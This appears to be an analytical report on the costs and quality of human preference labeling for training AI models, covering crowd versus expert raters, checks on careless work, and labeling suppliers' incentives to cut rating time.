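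Developers who hire experts through a supplier pay more than the expert's wage. Sacra, an investment-research firm, estimates that the supplier Mercor pays 60% to 70% of its gross revenue to contractors. At that rate, an expert who earns $110 an hour costs the developer about $157 to $183 an hour.

### What projects have paid per item

Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 to check one claim from scratch, with three ratings at $2.50 each. The whole job took 294 hours of rating and cost $14,632, or about $50 an hour. That money went to the labeling company, so the raters probably earned less.

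The price per claim is modest, but an average answer contained 11.3 claims, so checking a whole answer cost about $85. Checking only the claims that directly answered the question would have cost about $21. A developer with a cheap way to identify those claims could save money, but would miss false statements elsewhere in the answer.

Marking errors without researching them is much cheaper. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), crowd raters marked errors in short weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that AI models had written from data. The raters, who had passed a qualifying task, earned about £9 an hour and took 129 seconds per text. The cost was about $500 per 1,000 texts.

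Kasner and colleagues then examined 108 of the raters' marks and judged 45% of them correct. Another 19% were partly correct or put a fault in the wrong category, and 29% were wrong. If these figures are typical, each correct mark costs more than twice as much as the average mark, not counting the cost of finding out which marks are correct. AI models made mistakes about as often, and two of them cost $3.60 and $10.50 per 1,000 texts.

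Simple judgments cost even less. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowd raters labeled opinions for £0.41 per text, which covered three ratings and the platform's fees. Liu and colleagues estimated that each comparison of two AI answers cost them $0.10 to $0.70. Their raters spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each. Some of the researchers also rated answers without pay, so another project might not be able to match that price.

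Graders in GDPval took 109 minutes to compare two pieces of professional work when they hadn't graded that task before. At $110 an hour, that comparison would cost about $200.

### A budget for 1,000 items

Suppose three crowd raters each earn $20 an hour and spend 5 minutes on an item, for a total of $5. One expert who earns $110 an hour and spends 30 minutes on it costs $55. As in the earlier example, the crowd raters share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 20% of items, so their majority is wrong on 23.4% of items overall. The expert is wrong 10% of the time on every kind of item. These figures are assumptions, and the costs exclude tools, recruitment and the supplier's margin.

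The table shows what the developer gets by changing this arrangement for 1,000 items. In the last row, the developer knows in advance which 200 items the misconception affects.

| Change | Extra cost | Errors avoided | Cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert rates every item | $50,000 | 134 | $373 |
| Eleven crowd raters per item | $13,333 | 34 | About $400 |
| One expert rates only the 200 affected items | $10,000 | 180 | $56 |

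Using the expert selectively is cheaper and more accurate than having her rate every item. It leaves about 54 errors in the data instead of 100, because the crowd's majority is wrong on only 4.3% of the items that the misconception doesn't affect. The expert is wrong more often on those items, and her labels cost eleven times as much.

The result depends on how often the expert correctly rates the items that mislead the crowd. If she were wrong on 30% of them, she would avoid 140 errors at $71 each, which is still far cheaper than sending her everything.

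Extra crowd raters seem poor value here because they can't correct the misconception. If each rater were still wrong on 30% of items but made errors independently, going from three raters to eleven would prevent 138 errors, at about $97 per error.

Monitoring the raters adds to both budgets. Testing one crowd rater with 100 hidden items that contain planted errors would cost about $167 at these rates, while testing an expert the same way would cost $5,500. A project with many experts who each rate only a few items could easily spend more on testing them than on their work.

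### Finding the items that need an expert

The $56 figure assumes that someone already knows which items the crowd gets wrong. Methods for dividing work between cheap and expensive labelers usually rely on a measure of uncertainty instead.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes one such method. Each cheap label comes with an uncertainty score, U. If U is below a threshold, u, the project keeps the cheap label, and otherwise it pays for an expert's. With one cheap source, the expected cost of an item is:

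cheap price × P(U < u) + expert price × P(U ≥ u)

With several cheap sources, the method also learns which one to use for each item, taking their prices into account. The formula counts only the price of the label that the project keeps, but if the uncertainty score comes from disagreement between crowd raters, the developer has to pay for their ratings on every item, including those sent to the expert.

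*CrowdAgent* (2025) follows a similar plan, with AI models as the cheap labelers and human experts for critical or ambiguous items. On one dataset, it matched the accuracy of fully human labeling (88.45%) at a lower cost. The researchers tried several prices for human work, including those of a 2008 project that paid $8 for ten labels on each of 800 sentence pairs, or a tenth of a cent per label. The savings were substantial at every price, but their size depends on what a developer pays for human work.

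Sending ambiguous items to an expert does little to correct a misconception that everyone shares. In the budget example, the three crowd raters are unanimous on all 200 items that the misconception affects. They disagree on about 262 of the others, where their majority is usually right. Having an expert rate those 262 items would cost about $14,400 and prevent only six or seven errors, or about $2,200 per error.

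If the crowd's errors were independent, the same rule would be a better use of the expert's time than having her rate everything. The raters would disagree on 630 items, and sending her these would avoid 126 errors. This would cost $275 per error avoided, compared with $431 if she rated everything.

Lowering the uncertainty threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because about 27% of the crowd's unanimous labels are wrong in the example and the developer can't tell which ones from the votes. To bring the overall error rate close to the expert's 10%, the developer would have to send her nearly every item.

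Choosing which unanimous items to send to an expert requires information from outside the crowd. An expert could rate a random sample of these items to see whether the errors cluster, for example in questions about doses for children. A sample of 100 would cost $5,500 and contain about 27 wrong labels. If these were enough to identify exactly which kind of item to send to the expert, the cost per error avoided would be $86 over 1,000 items, including the sample, or $59 over 10,000.

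Real clusters are harder to isolate. Suppose a rule based on the prompt's subject picks out 60% of the affected items and, by mistake, 10% of the others. The expert again rates 200 items for an extra $10,000 but avoids only about 103 errors, at a cost of $97 per error. That is still almost four times as cost-effective as sending her every item.

Tools that judge differently from the raters, such as program tests or an automatic claim checker, can also find suspect labels. Seo and colleagues found 117 wrong human labels by reviewing 344 that conflicted with AI models' verdicts. At $55 a review, each wrong label found would cost about $160. But an AI model may have learned the same misconception as the raters, in which case it will miss their error.

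There seems to be little published evidence on how many shared errors any of these methods finds in preference ratings. A developer can measure this on its own data by having an expert rate some of the items the method did not pick out.

### More labels or better labels

For $55, a developer can buy one careful expert label, which will be wrong 10% of the time, or 33 five-minute labels from crowd raters. If all 33 labels are for the same item and the raters' errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If the raters make the same errors because they share misconceptions, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time.

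A developer training a reward model can spread the money across many items, because the model learns from patterns across many comparisons. By the earlier measure of how many labels the model needs at a given error rate, one label from an expert who is wrong 10% of the time is worth about nine from crowd raters who are wrong 30% of the time. Nine crowd labels cost $15, so the crowd is much better value as long as its errors are random.

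By the same measure, a majority vote of three crowd raters seems to be worth about two and a half single labels but costs as much as three. The developer would do slightly better to have the three raters label different comparisons, which would also cover more subjects. This is a better reason than cost alone for Ouyang and colleagues' decision to buy only one label per comparison. But paying for repeated or more careful ratings makes sense for a set of gold labels, since each one has to be right.

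None of this holds for systematic errors, which more labels from the same raters only reinforce.

The closest practical evidence comes from Liu and colleagues. Their reward model barely improved when they added 12 million uncurated comparisons to a small starting set, but it improved steadily as they added curated ones. A few hundred thousand curated comparisons were enough to beat the best earlier models. Even at the project's lowest price of 10 cents per comparison, paying people to label 12 million comparisons would have cost $1.2 million.

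This is a strong warning against buying volume alone. It doesn't settle whether one careful label is better than several quick ones, because the two datasets cost different amounts and differed in more than the time raters spent. A direct test would give two groups of raters the same budget and pool of prompts, have one group label quickly and the other carefully, and compare the models trained on their labels.

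### Error removed per dollar

Very few studies report both the cost of a protection and the errors it removed. For longer review and source passages, we can roughly estimate the cost by multiplying participants' time by an assumed wage of $20 an hour.

In the reading experiment by Pang and colleagues, raters without a time limit took up to three minutes per question, which cost $1.00. A 45-second rating would cost $0.25. Accuracy was 43 percentage points higher without the limit, so the extra time cost less than $2 per error avoided. Writers had designed those questions so that hurried readers would get them wrong, so this is close to the best case for longer review.

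In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who read ten Wikipedia passages took two and a half minutes per claim, which cost $0.83, and were right 14 percentage points more often than people without help. Each error avoided would therefore cost at most about $6, assuming unaided judgments took no time. On the same assumption, AI-written explanations would cost at most about $2 per error avoided, but voting would then remove fewer of the remaining errors.

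| Protection | Cost per error avoided | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Longer review | Less than $2 on reading questions | Ratings of AI outputs under different time limits |
| Source passages | At most $6 on short claims | The cost of the search system, and results on long answers |
| Expert raters | Unknown | Cost and accuracy for experts and crowd raters on the same AI outputs |
| Rubrics | Unknown | The cost of writing them, and human accuracy without one |
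| Required checks and second reviews | Unknown | The errors that remain with and without the check, and its cost |

The known figures don't show that time and sources are better value than expertise. They come from tasks where the evidence was in front of the reader, and the $373 figure for an expert is based on invented error rates. On GPQA's science questions, skilled non-experts got two thirds of the answers wrong after spending more than half an hour on each. At $20 an hour, that much crowd time costs over $10 per question, and another $10 of it would probably have improved their answers very little.

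## Why labeling companies cut these protections

A developer that wants careful ratings usually buys them from a labeling company, which pays for the extra time, second reviews and experts' wages. Shortening the time per item lowers the labeling company's costs the same day, but if more wrong labels get through as a result, nobody may ever connect them with the shorter time.

### What each party can see

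Rating work often passes through several companies. Google hires GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, to rate answers from its Gemini chatbot. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarizes a Wired report that GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 "super raters", including teachers, writers and people with advanced degrees. GlobalLogic used subcontractors to keep up with recruitment, and one worker said the subcontractors' raters earned about $10 an hour less for the same work. Google doesn't publish the total, but The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors.

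| Party | Can easily see | Has trouble seeing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Price, number of labels, delivery date | How much care went into each label |
| Labeling company | Each rater's speed and output | Whether a label is right, and how it affects the model |
| Rater | How carefully she worked, and what she didn't know | Who uses her rating, and for what |

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers pool the labels of many raters and often add AI-generated data, so they can't trace a fault in the finished model to the rater who caused it.

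Raters know best which checks they skipped, but they have few ways to tell the developer. In *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reported for Bloomberg that raters working on Bard, Gemini's predecessor, could reach Google only through a comment box on each task. One of them, Ed Stackhouse, wrote to Congress that the pace of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". His employer, Appen, dismissed him and five colleagues the next month, citing business conditions. They filed a labor complaint and got their jobs back within weeks.

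In February 2025 a union accused GlobalLogic of banning talk about wages on its internal forums and firing a rater who had raised the subject (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). The complaint concerned pay, but raters who fear for their jobs are probably also less willing to report that a time limit is too short.

### Why careless rating is hard to detect

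Liu and colleagues studied how many labels a company has to check before it knows whether a rater is careful. In their model, a rater judges a share q of her items carefully and picks a winner at random on the rest. An expert then judges some of the same items. The rater and the expert agree at this rate:

agreement = 1/2 + q × s / 2, where s = (2p − 1)(2e − 1)

Here p is the chance that a careful rater prefers output A, and e is the chance that the expert does. If both prefer A 90% of the time, s is 0.64. If the outputs are close in quality and both prefer A only 60% of the time, s falls to 0.04, and even a perfectly careful rater agrees with the expert barely more often than by chance.

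The table applies this formula to two raters, one careful on every item and one careful on 80% of them. The last column shows how many items the expert must check to tell them apart with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other, if every comparison is equally close.

| Chance that a careful rater, and the expert, prefers A | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful on 80% | Items to check |
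|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.0% | 75.6% | About 440 |
| 70% | 58.0% | 56.4% | About 10,300 |
| 60% | 52.0% | 51.6% | About 170,000 |

Liu and colleagues also calculated a best case, in which the checker knows how the whole population would vote on each item. On three of four real preference datasets, the company would still need to check 100 to 500 labels per rater. It would need far fewer on the fourth, where the better answer was usually clear. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly assessment could therefore mean checking a few hundred of them. A company that could afford so many expert checks could have the experts do the rating instead, though it would then have to assess the experts.

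One proposed alternative is cheaper and doesn't need an expert. The company gives a rater some items twice and checks whether she repeats her choices. Suppose careful raters repeat themselves 99% of the time. A rater who is careful on only 80% of items would repeat herself 89% of the time, and the company would need about 50 repeated items to tell her from a careful rater. If careful raters repeat themselves only 90% of the time, it would need about 200.

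Repeating items catches careless raters only if they choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will make the same choice each time without reading either answer. Raters who hold a misconception or remember their first choice will also pass. Repeated items can therefore reveal random error but not systematic error, and a company that ties pay to consistency may teach raters to adopt a simple rule and stick to it.

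### What a supplier gains from a shorter limit

The model has only a developer and a rater, but a labeling company between them has its own reason to hurry raters. Suppose a developer pays the company $5 per comparison and the company pays raters $20 an hour. If each comparison takes ten minutes, wages come to $3.33 and the company keeps $1.67. If it cuts the time limit to five minutes, wages fall to $1.67 and it keeps $3.33. On the earlier illustrative curve with an 80% ceiling, accuracy would fall from 75.9% to 69.0%.

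The developer could detect a drop of this size cheaply. It needs only the supplier's average, so it can spread its checks across all the raters. About 440 items with gold labels would be enough, again with a 5% risk of error either way. At $55 per expert label, the check would cost about $24,000, or 5% of the price of an order for 100,000 comparisons.

The difficulty of judging quality explains well why careless raters escape notice, but it explains less well why a large developer wouldn't know how accurate its supplier is. A developer that doesn't check may have decided that the labels are good enough, or it may be buying judgments of taste, for which no gold labels exist.

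Raters who earn a fixed amount per item face a similar choice. On the same curve, a rater who spends ten minutes on an item instead of three raises her accuracy by about 12 percentage points. If she values her time at $20 an hour, the extra seven minutes cost her $2.33. When the company checks 5% of her work, the extra care lowers her risk of being caught in an error by only 0.6 percentage points per item. She would have to lose about $376 for each error caught to make the extra time worthwhile, so paying her for the ten minutes is much simpler.

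### Shorter limits and fewer skips

Many of the documented cuts affected people rating Google's AI. Alba interviewed six contract workers and saw documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for some tasks. Under the guidelines, raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and they didn't need to do "a rigorous fact check" to judge helpfulness. Raters without specific expertise judged answers on subjects including state laws and medication doses.

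In one example from the guidelines, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines classed this as a minor error, which is reasonable for such a broad question. But the instructions also covered evidence a rater could use to find the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A wrong dose is never a minor error, and raters need time to use such evidence.

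Google replied that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation instead of accuracy, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. Stackhouse said an automated system flagged raters who worked too slowly. Google disputed this and said Appen handled performance reviews.

Google also said that the ratings "don't directly impact" its models' output. That could be true even if Google used them in RLHF, where ratings affect the model through a reward model, so the statement doesn't show whether these raters' mistakes entered training.

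In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that GlobalLogic's raters could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the old rules told raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", while the new rules told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could skip a task only if much of the information was missing or if the content was harmful and required special consent. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the item to someone better qualified.

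Google answered that raters also judge style and format, and that their combined ratings help it measure how well its systems work. A person who knows no chemistry can tell whether a chemistry answer is badly laid out. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) found Google's explanation broadly plausible but still saw cause for concern.

Whether the new rule does harm depends on how the developer uses the rater's note. If the rating page records accuracy separately from style, the developer can discard accuracy scores that carry a note and lose very little. If the page asks for one overall score, the rater's guess about the chemistry becomes part of the label. Google didn't explain in its replies how it uses the notes.

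In September 2025 The Guardian reported that a rating timer had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and Wired reported timers of five minutes. On the illustrative curve, cutting time lowers accuracy more when the timer is already short. Going from 30 minutes to 15 lowers accuracy by only 1.4 points, but going from 15 to 5 lowers it by another 9.5.

Google usually responds to complaints about working conditions by saying that its suppliers are the employers. In 2023 it said that suppliers determine raters' hours and tasks, and in 2025 it added that it audits suppliers against a code of conduct. A developer can truthfully say that it doesn't set raters' time limits, even if the price and deadline it negotiated leave the supplier little choice.

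All of this evidence is workers' accounts and internal documents, and reporters are more likely to hear from unhappy workers than contented ones. Nobody has published a measurement of how many more wrong labels a shorter timer or the skip rule caused.

### Unqualified raters and chatbot answers

A labeling company can also save money by not checking who its raters are. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes Inc. magazine's investigation of Scale AI, one of the largest labeling companies. Inc. obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a program in 2023 and 2024 that was supposed to provide Google with specialists. The documents contain complaints about contributors who wrote gibberish, gave false information or submitted reasoning generated by GPT.

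A former manager who had reviewed contributors' work said clients required certain degrees, but nobody verified them. The manager also said Scale AI once assigned 800 spammers to the team, too many for reviewers to track down. Former contractors told Inc. many spammers still got paid. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect AI-written text.

Scale AI said the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before customers received anything. Both accounts could be partly true, because a filter that stops gibberish might still let through a fluent wrong answer from someone with a fake degree.

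Google stopped working with Scale AI in 2025, after Meta bought a 49% stake in it. OpenAI began phasing out its work with the company at about the same time, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). These decisions show that developers can leave a supplier, but they are poor evidence that developers leave over bad labels, because both became public just after a competitor invested in the company.

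Even a qualified person may hand the work to a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, summarize research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for AI-written text that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. They warn that the figure may not apply to tasks less suited to language models.

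A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), put the share at about 30% when workers had no instructions about language models. Asking them not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. But workers who were asked to avoid language models submitted summaries with fewer of the keywords that carried essential information. This gives a labeling company a reason to tolerate chatbot use, because a chatbot's work may look better to a supervisor who inspects one item at a time.

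Both studies measured writing, so the share of raters who copy a chatbot's verdicts may be different. Copying would be harder to notice in ratings, since a rating can be a single click. It could also make voting useless, because a developer that pays for three independent human judgments could be getting the same chatbot's judgment each time.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

Deadlines probably explain much of what happened with Bard. Google was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT, and the raters told Alba that their workload had grown and their tasks had become more complex. Deadlines explain the shorter timers two years later less well, unless competition between developers has made the work as urgent all year as it is before a product launch.

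A shortage of experts could explain the skip rule. If few raters know any law, the prompts they skip pile up, and telling everyone to rate what they can clears the queue. But a shortage doesn't explain time limits on work that any careful reader could do. It also fits badly with at least one expert project, described below, where the client shortened the time limit while the workforce was tripling.

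Piece pay gives raters a reason to hurry, which helps explain why spamming was worthwhile. A company that pays by the hour has a reason to impose a timer, because it then pays for slow work. Changing how raters are paid therefore shifts the incentive to rush between raters and the company, unless somebody also pays for accuracy.

The most defensible explanation is that cheap labels are good enough for many purposes. Non-experts can judge tone and formatting, a reward model can learn from labels with a fair amount of random error, and MultiPref's models rank in the same order whether experts or crowd workers rate them. On this view, a developer that pays for half an hour of work per item wastes money that could buy more labels.

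This argument holds only if errors made in haste are random, and they probably aren't. A rater with three minutes and no knowledge of the subject has little to go on except length, polish and confidence, which mislead many raters in the same direction. Fast, cheap ratings make sense for judging whether an answer is polite, but they are much harder to defend for judging whether it gives the right dose of a medicine.

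No report isolates the effect of any one of these causes. Most likely, deadlines, wages and shortages create the pressure to cut, and companies cut these protections first because quality is hard for clients to see. A client will notice missing labels at once but may not notice that the labels were made with less care.

### More experts on similar terms

Developers have spent far more on experts since these reports began. Mercor's annualized gross revenue rose from $760 million to about $2 billion in the four months to June 2026, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. The company says it has more than 30,000 experts and accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants. Scale AI's platform Outlier now recruits American doctors and advertises much higher pay for them than for work in Swahili or Tagalog.

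Hiring raters with better credentials doesn't guarantee that they get more time for each task. In October 2026 Bianet interviewed a communications expert, under the name Victoria, whom a talent broker had hired for a project at a leading AI developer. She said that soon after she started, the client sharply reduced the time for each task, and she lost her pay for any task that ran over. By her account, the number of people on the project tripled, and new tasks disappeared within seconds. Her work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changes to the guidelines.

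Under rules like these, an expert who finds something suspicious near the end of her allotted time has to choose between checking it and getting paid. Raters also compete for tasks, so one who stops to consider whether a task suits her may lose it.

Victoria is one anonymous worker, but others describe similar conditions. The Argentine news site Infobae reports on a November 2026 essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has interviewed platform workers for six years. Posada cites the journalist Josh Dzieza, who spoke to more than 30 people, nearly all of whom described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer's project for Meta ended, and the same work reappeared days later under another name at a lower rate.

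Posada argues that a higher credential raises the advertised rate but leaves the platform in control of pay and conditions. Outlier's terms let it delay payment during an investigation and close an account immediately for any reason. He says the 2021 terms of Remotasks, Scale AI's platform for cheaper labeling work, had the same wording.

Some expert projects include checks, but the pay can weaken them. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* (circe), an AI researcher describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier. Other mathematicians had to approve every problem and its answer. Half the friend's own tasks were such reviews, which paid half as much per hour as writing problems. He earned nothing for a problem that the model solved quickly.

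Like the filter that concentrated faulty questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, that last rule favors problems with wrong official answers, because they are more likely to earn their authors money. The reviewer is the main protection against such problems, but the company pays her half as much to find them. This is a second-hand account of one worker's experience, and other projects may pay reviewers better.

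GDPval shows that a project can screen experts and give them time, but OpenAI published this test under its own name, so outsiders could examine its methods. Nobody outside a company sees its routine training data, and no public survey shows whether the time per expert rating has risen or fallen across the industry. Bianet also notes that some workers thrive on these platforms.

Labeling companies may find it easier to sell expert credentials than careful work. A developer can ask for a doctor and get some proof of the doctor's credentials, but it can't see whether the doctor spent two minutes or twenty on a task. That would explain why spending on experts has grown so quickly while workers still complain of shrinking time limits.

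Several lawsuits concern the same platforms. Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. By mid-November 2026, a California court had given the settlement only provisional approval. Plaintiffs in a Texas suit accuse Mercor of misclassifying lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors, monitoring their screens and deducting hours before paying them. Mercor has asked the court to send the case to individual arbitration.

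These cases are about money and employment status, and no court has ruled on whether such practices lead to worse labels. But if the claim about deducted hours is true, it also matters for accuracy, because monitoring software can count time spent checking a source as idle, and raters who expect to lose pay for checking sources will do it less.

### Contract terms that would reward care

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of tying a rater's pay to checks of her work. Under a bonus contract, she receives a base salary plus a fixed bonus if enough of her checked items pass. Under a linear contract, her pay rises steadily with the share that pass. For each contract, they measured how much worse off the company is than it would be if it could directly observe how carefully she works.

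With n checked items, this shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for the linear contract. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its original size with the bonus and to 25% with the linear contract. They also proved that no other kind of contract can make it shrink at a faster rate than the linear one.

The bonus works less well because it rewards extra care only near the threshold. A rater well above it gains almost nothing by improving, and one far below it has no realistic chance of reaching it. Linear pay gives both a reason to improve. The result assumes raters dislike unpredictable pay. For a rater who cares only about her average earnings, the right linear contract would be ideal with any number of checks.

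The same idea can apply to the labeling company. In the earlier example, cutting the limit from ten minutes to five earned the company an extra $1.67 per comparison but lowered accuracy by 7 points. If the developer lowers the price per comparison by more than 24 cents for each point of accuracy lost, the company earns less by making the cut.

With 440 checked items, measurement error could make the estimate of the supplier's accuracy wrong by about 4 percentage points in either direction, which would change a $5 price by nearly a dollar. A large supplier can absorb such swings over many orders, but an individual rater can't. The contract should therefore prevent the supplier from passing the deductions on to raters who weren't paid for enough time to do better.

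Several other terms address particular cuts:

- The developer sets a minimum paid time per item, and raters keep their pay when they run over the limit and record what they were checking.
- It pays the supplier a handling fee for items that raters return as outside their expertise, so the supplier has less reason to ban skipping.
- Reviewers earn at least as much per hour as the people whose work they review.
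- The supplier discloses the time spent on each label, the rater's verified qualifications and any use of subcontractors.

None of these measures works without some inspection. Raters can meet a minimum time by sitting idle, and a supplier that knows which items the developer will check can give those items to its best raters. The developer has to choose its sample after delivery and have people outside the supplier judge it. It should also ask for timings and source links instead of recordings of raters' screens. A security breach connected with Mercor exposed screenshots of workers' computers, interview recordings and facial data, according to Bianet.

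Developers already attach some conditions to these contracts, and OpenAI told AFP (2025) that it takes action when a supplier breaches them. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association wants a code of conduct that would guarantee raters an employment contract with equitable pay, breaks, freedom to organize and psychological support. The code is meant to protect workers and wouldn't require anyone to check labels. But raters with secure jobs could tell a developer that three minutes is too short to check a dose, particularly if the contract gave them a way to reach the developer without going through their employer.
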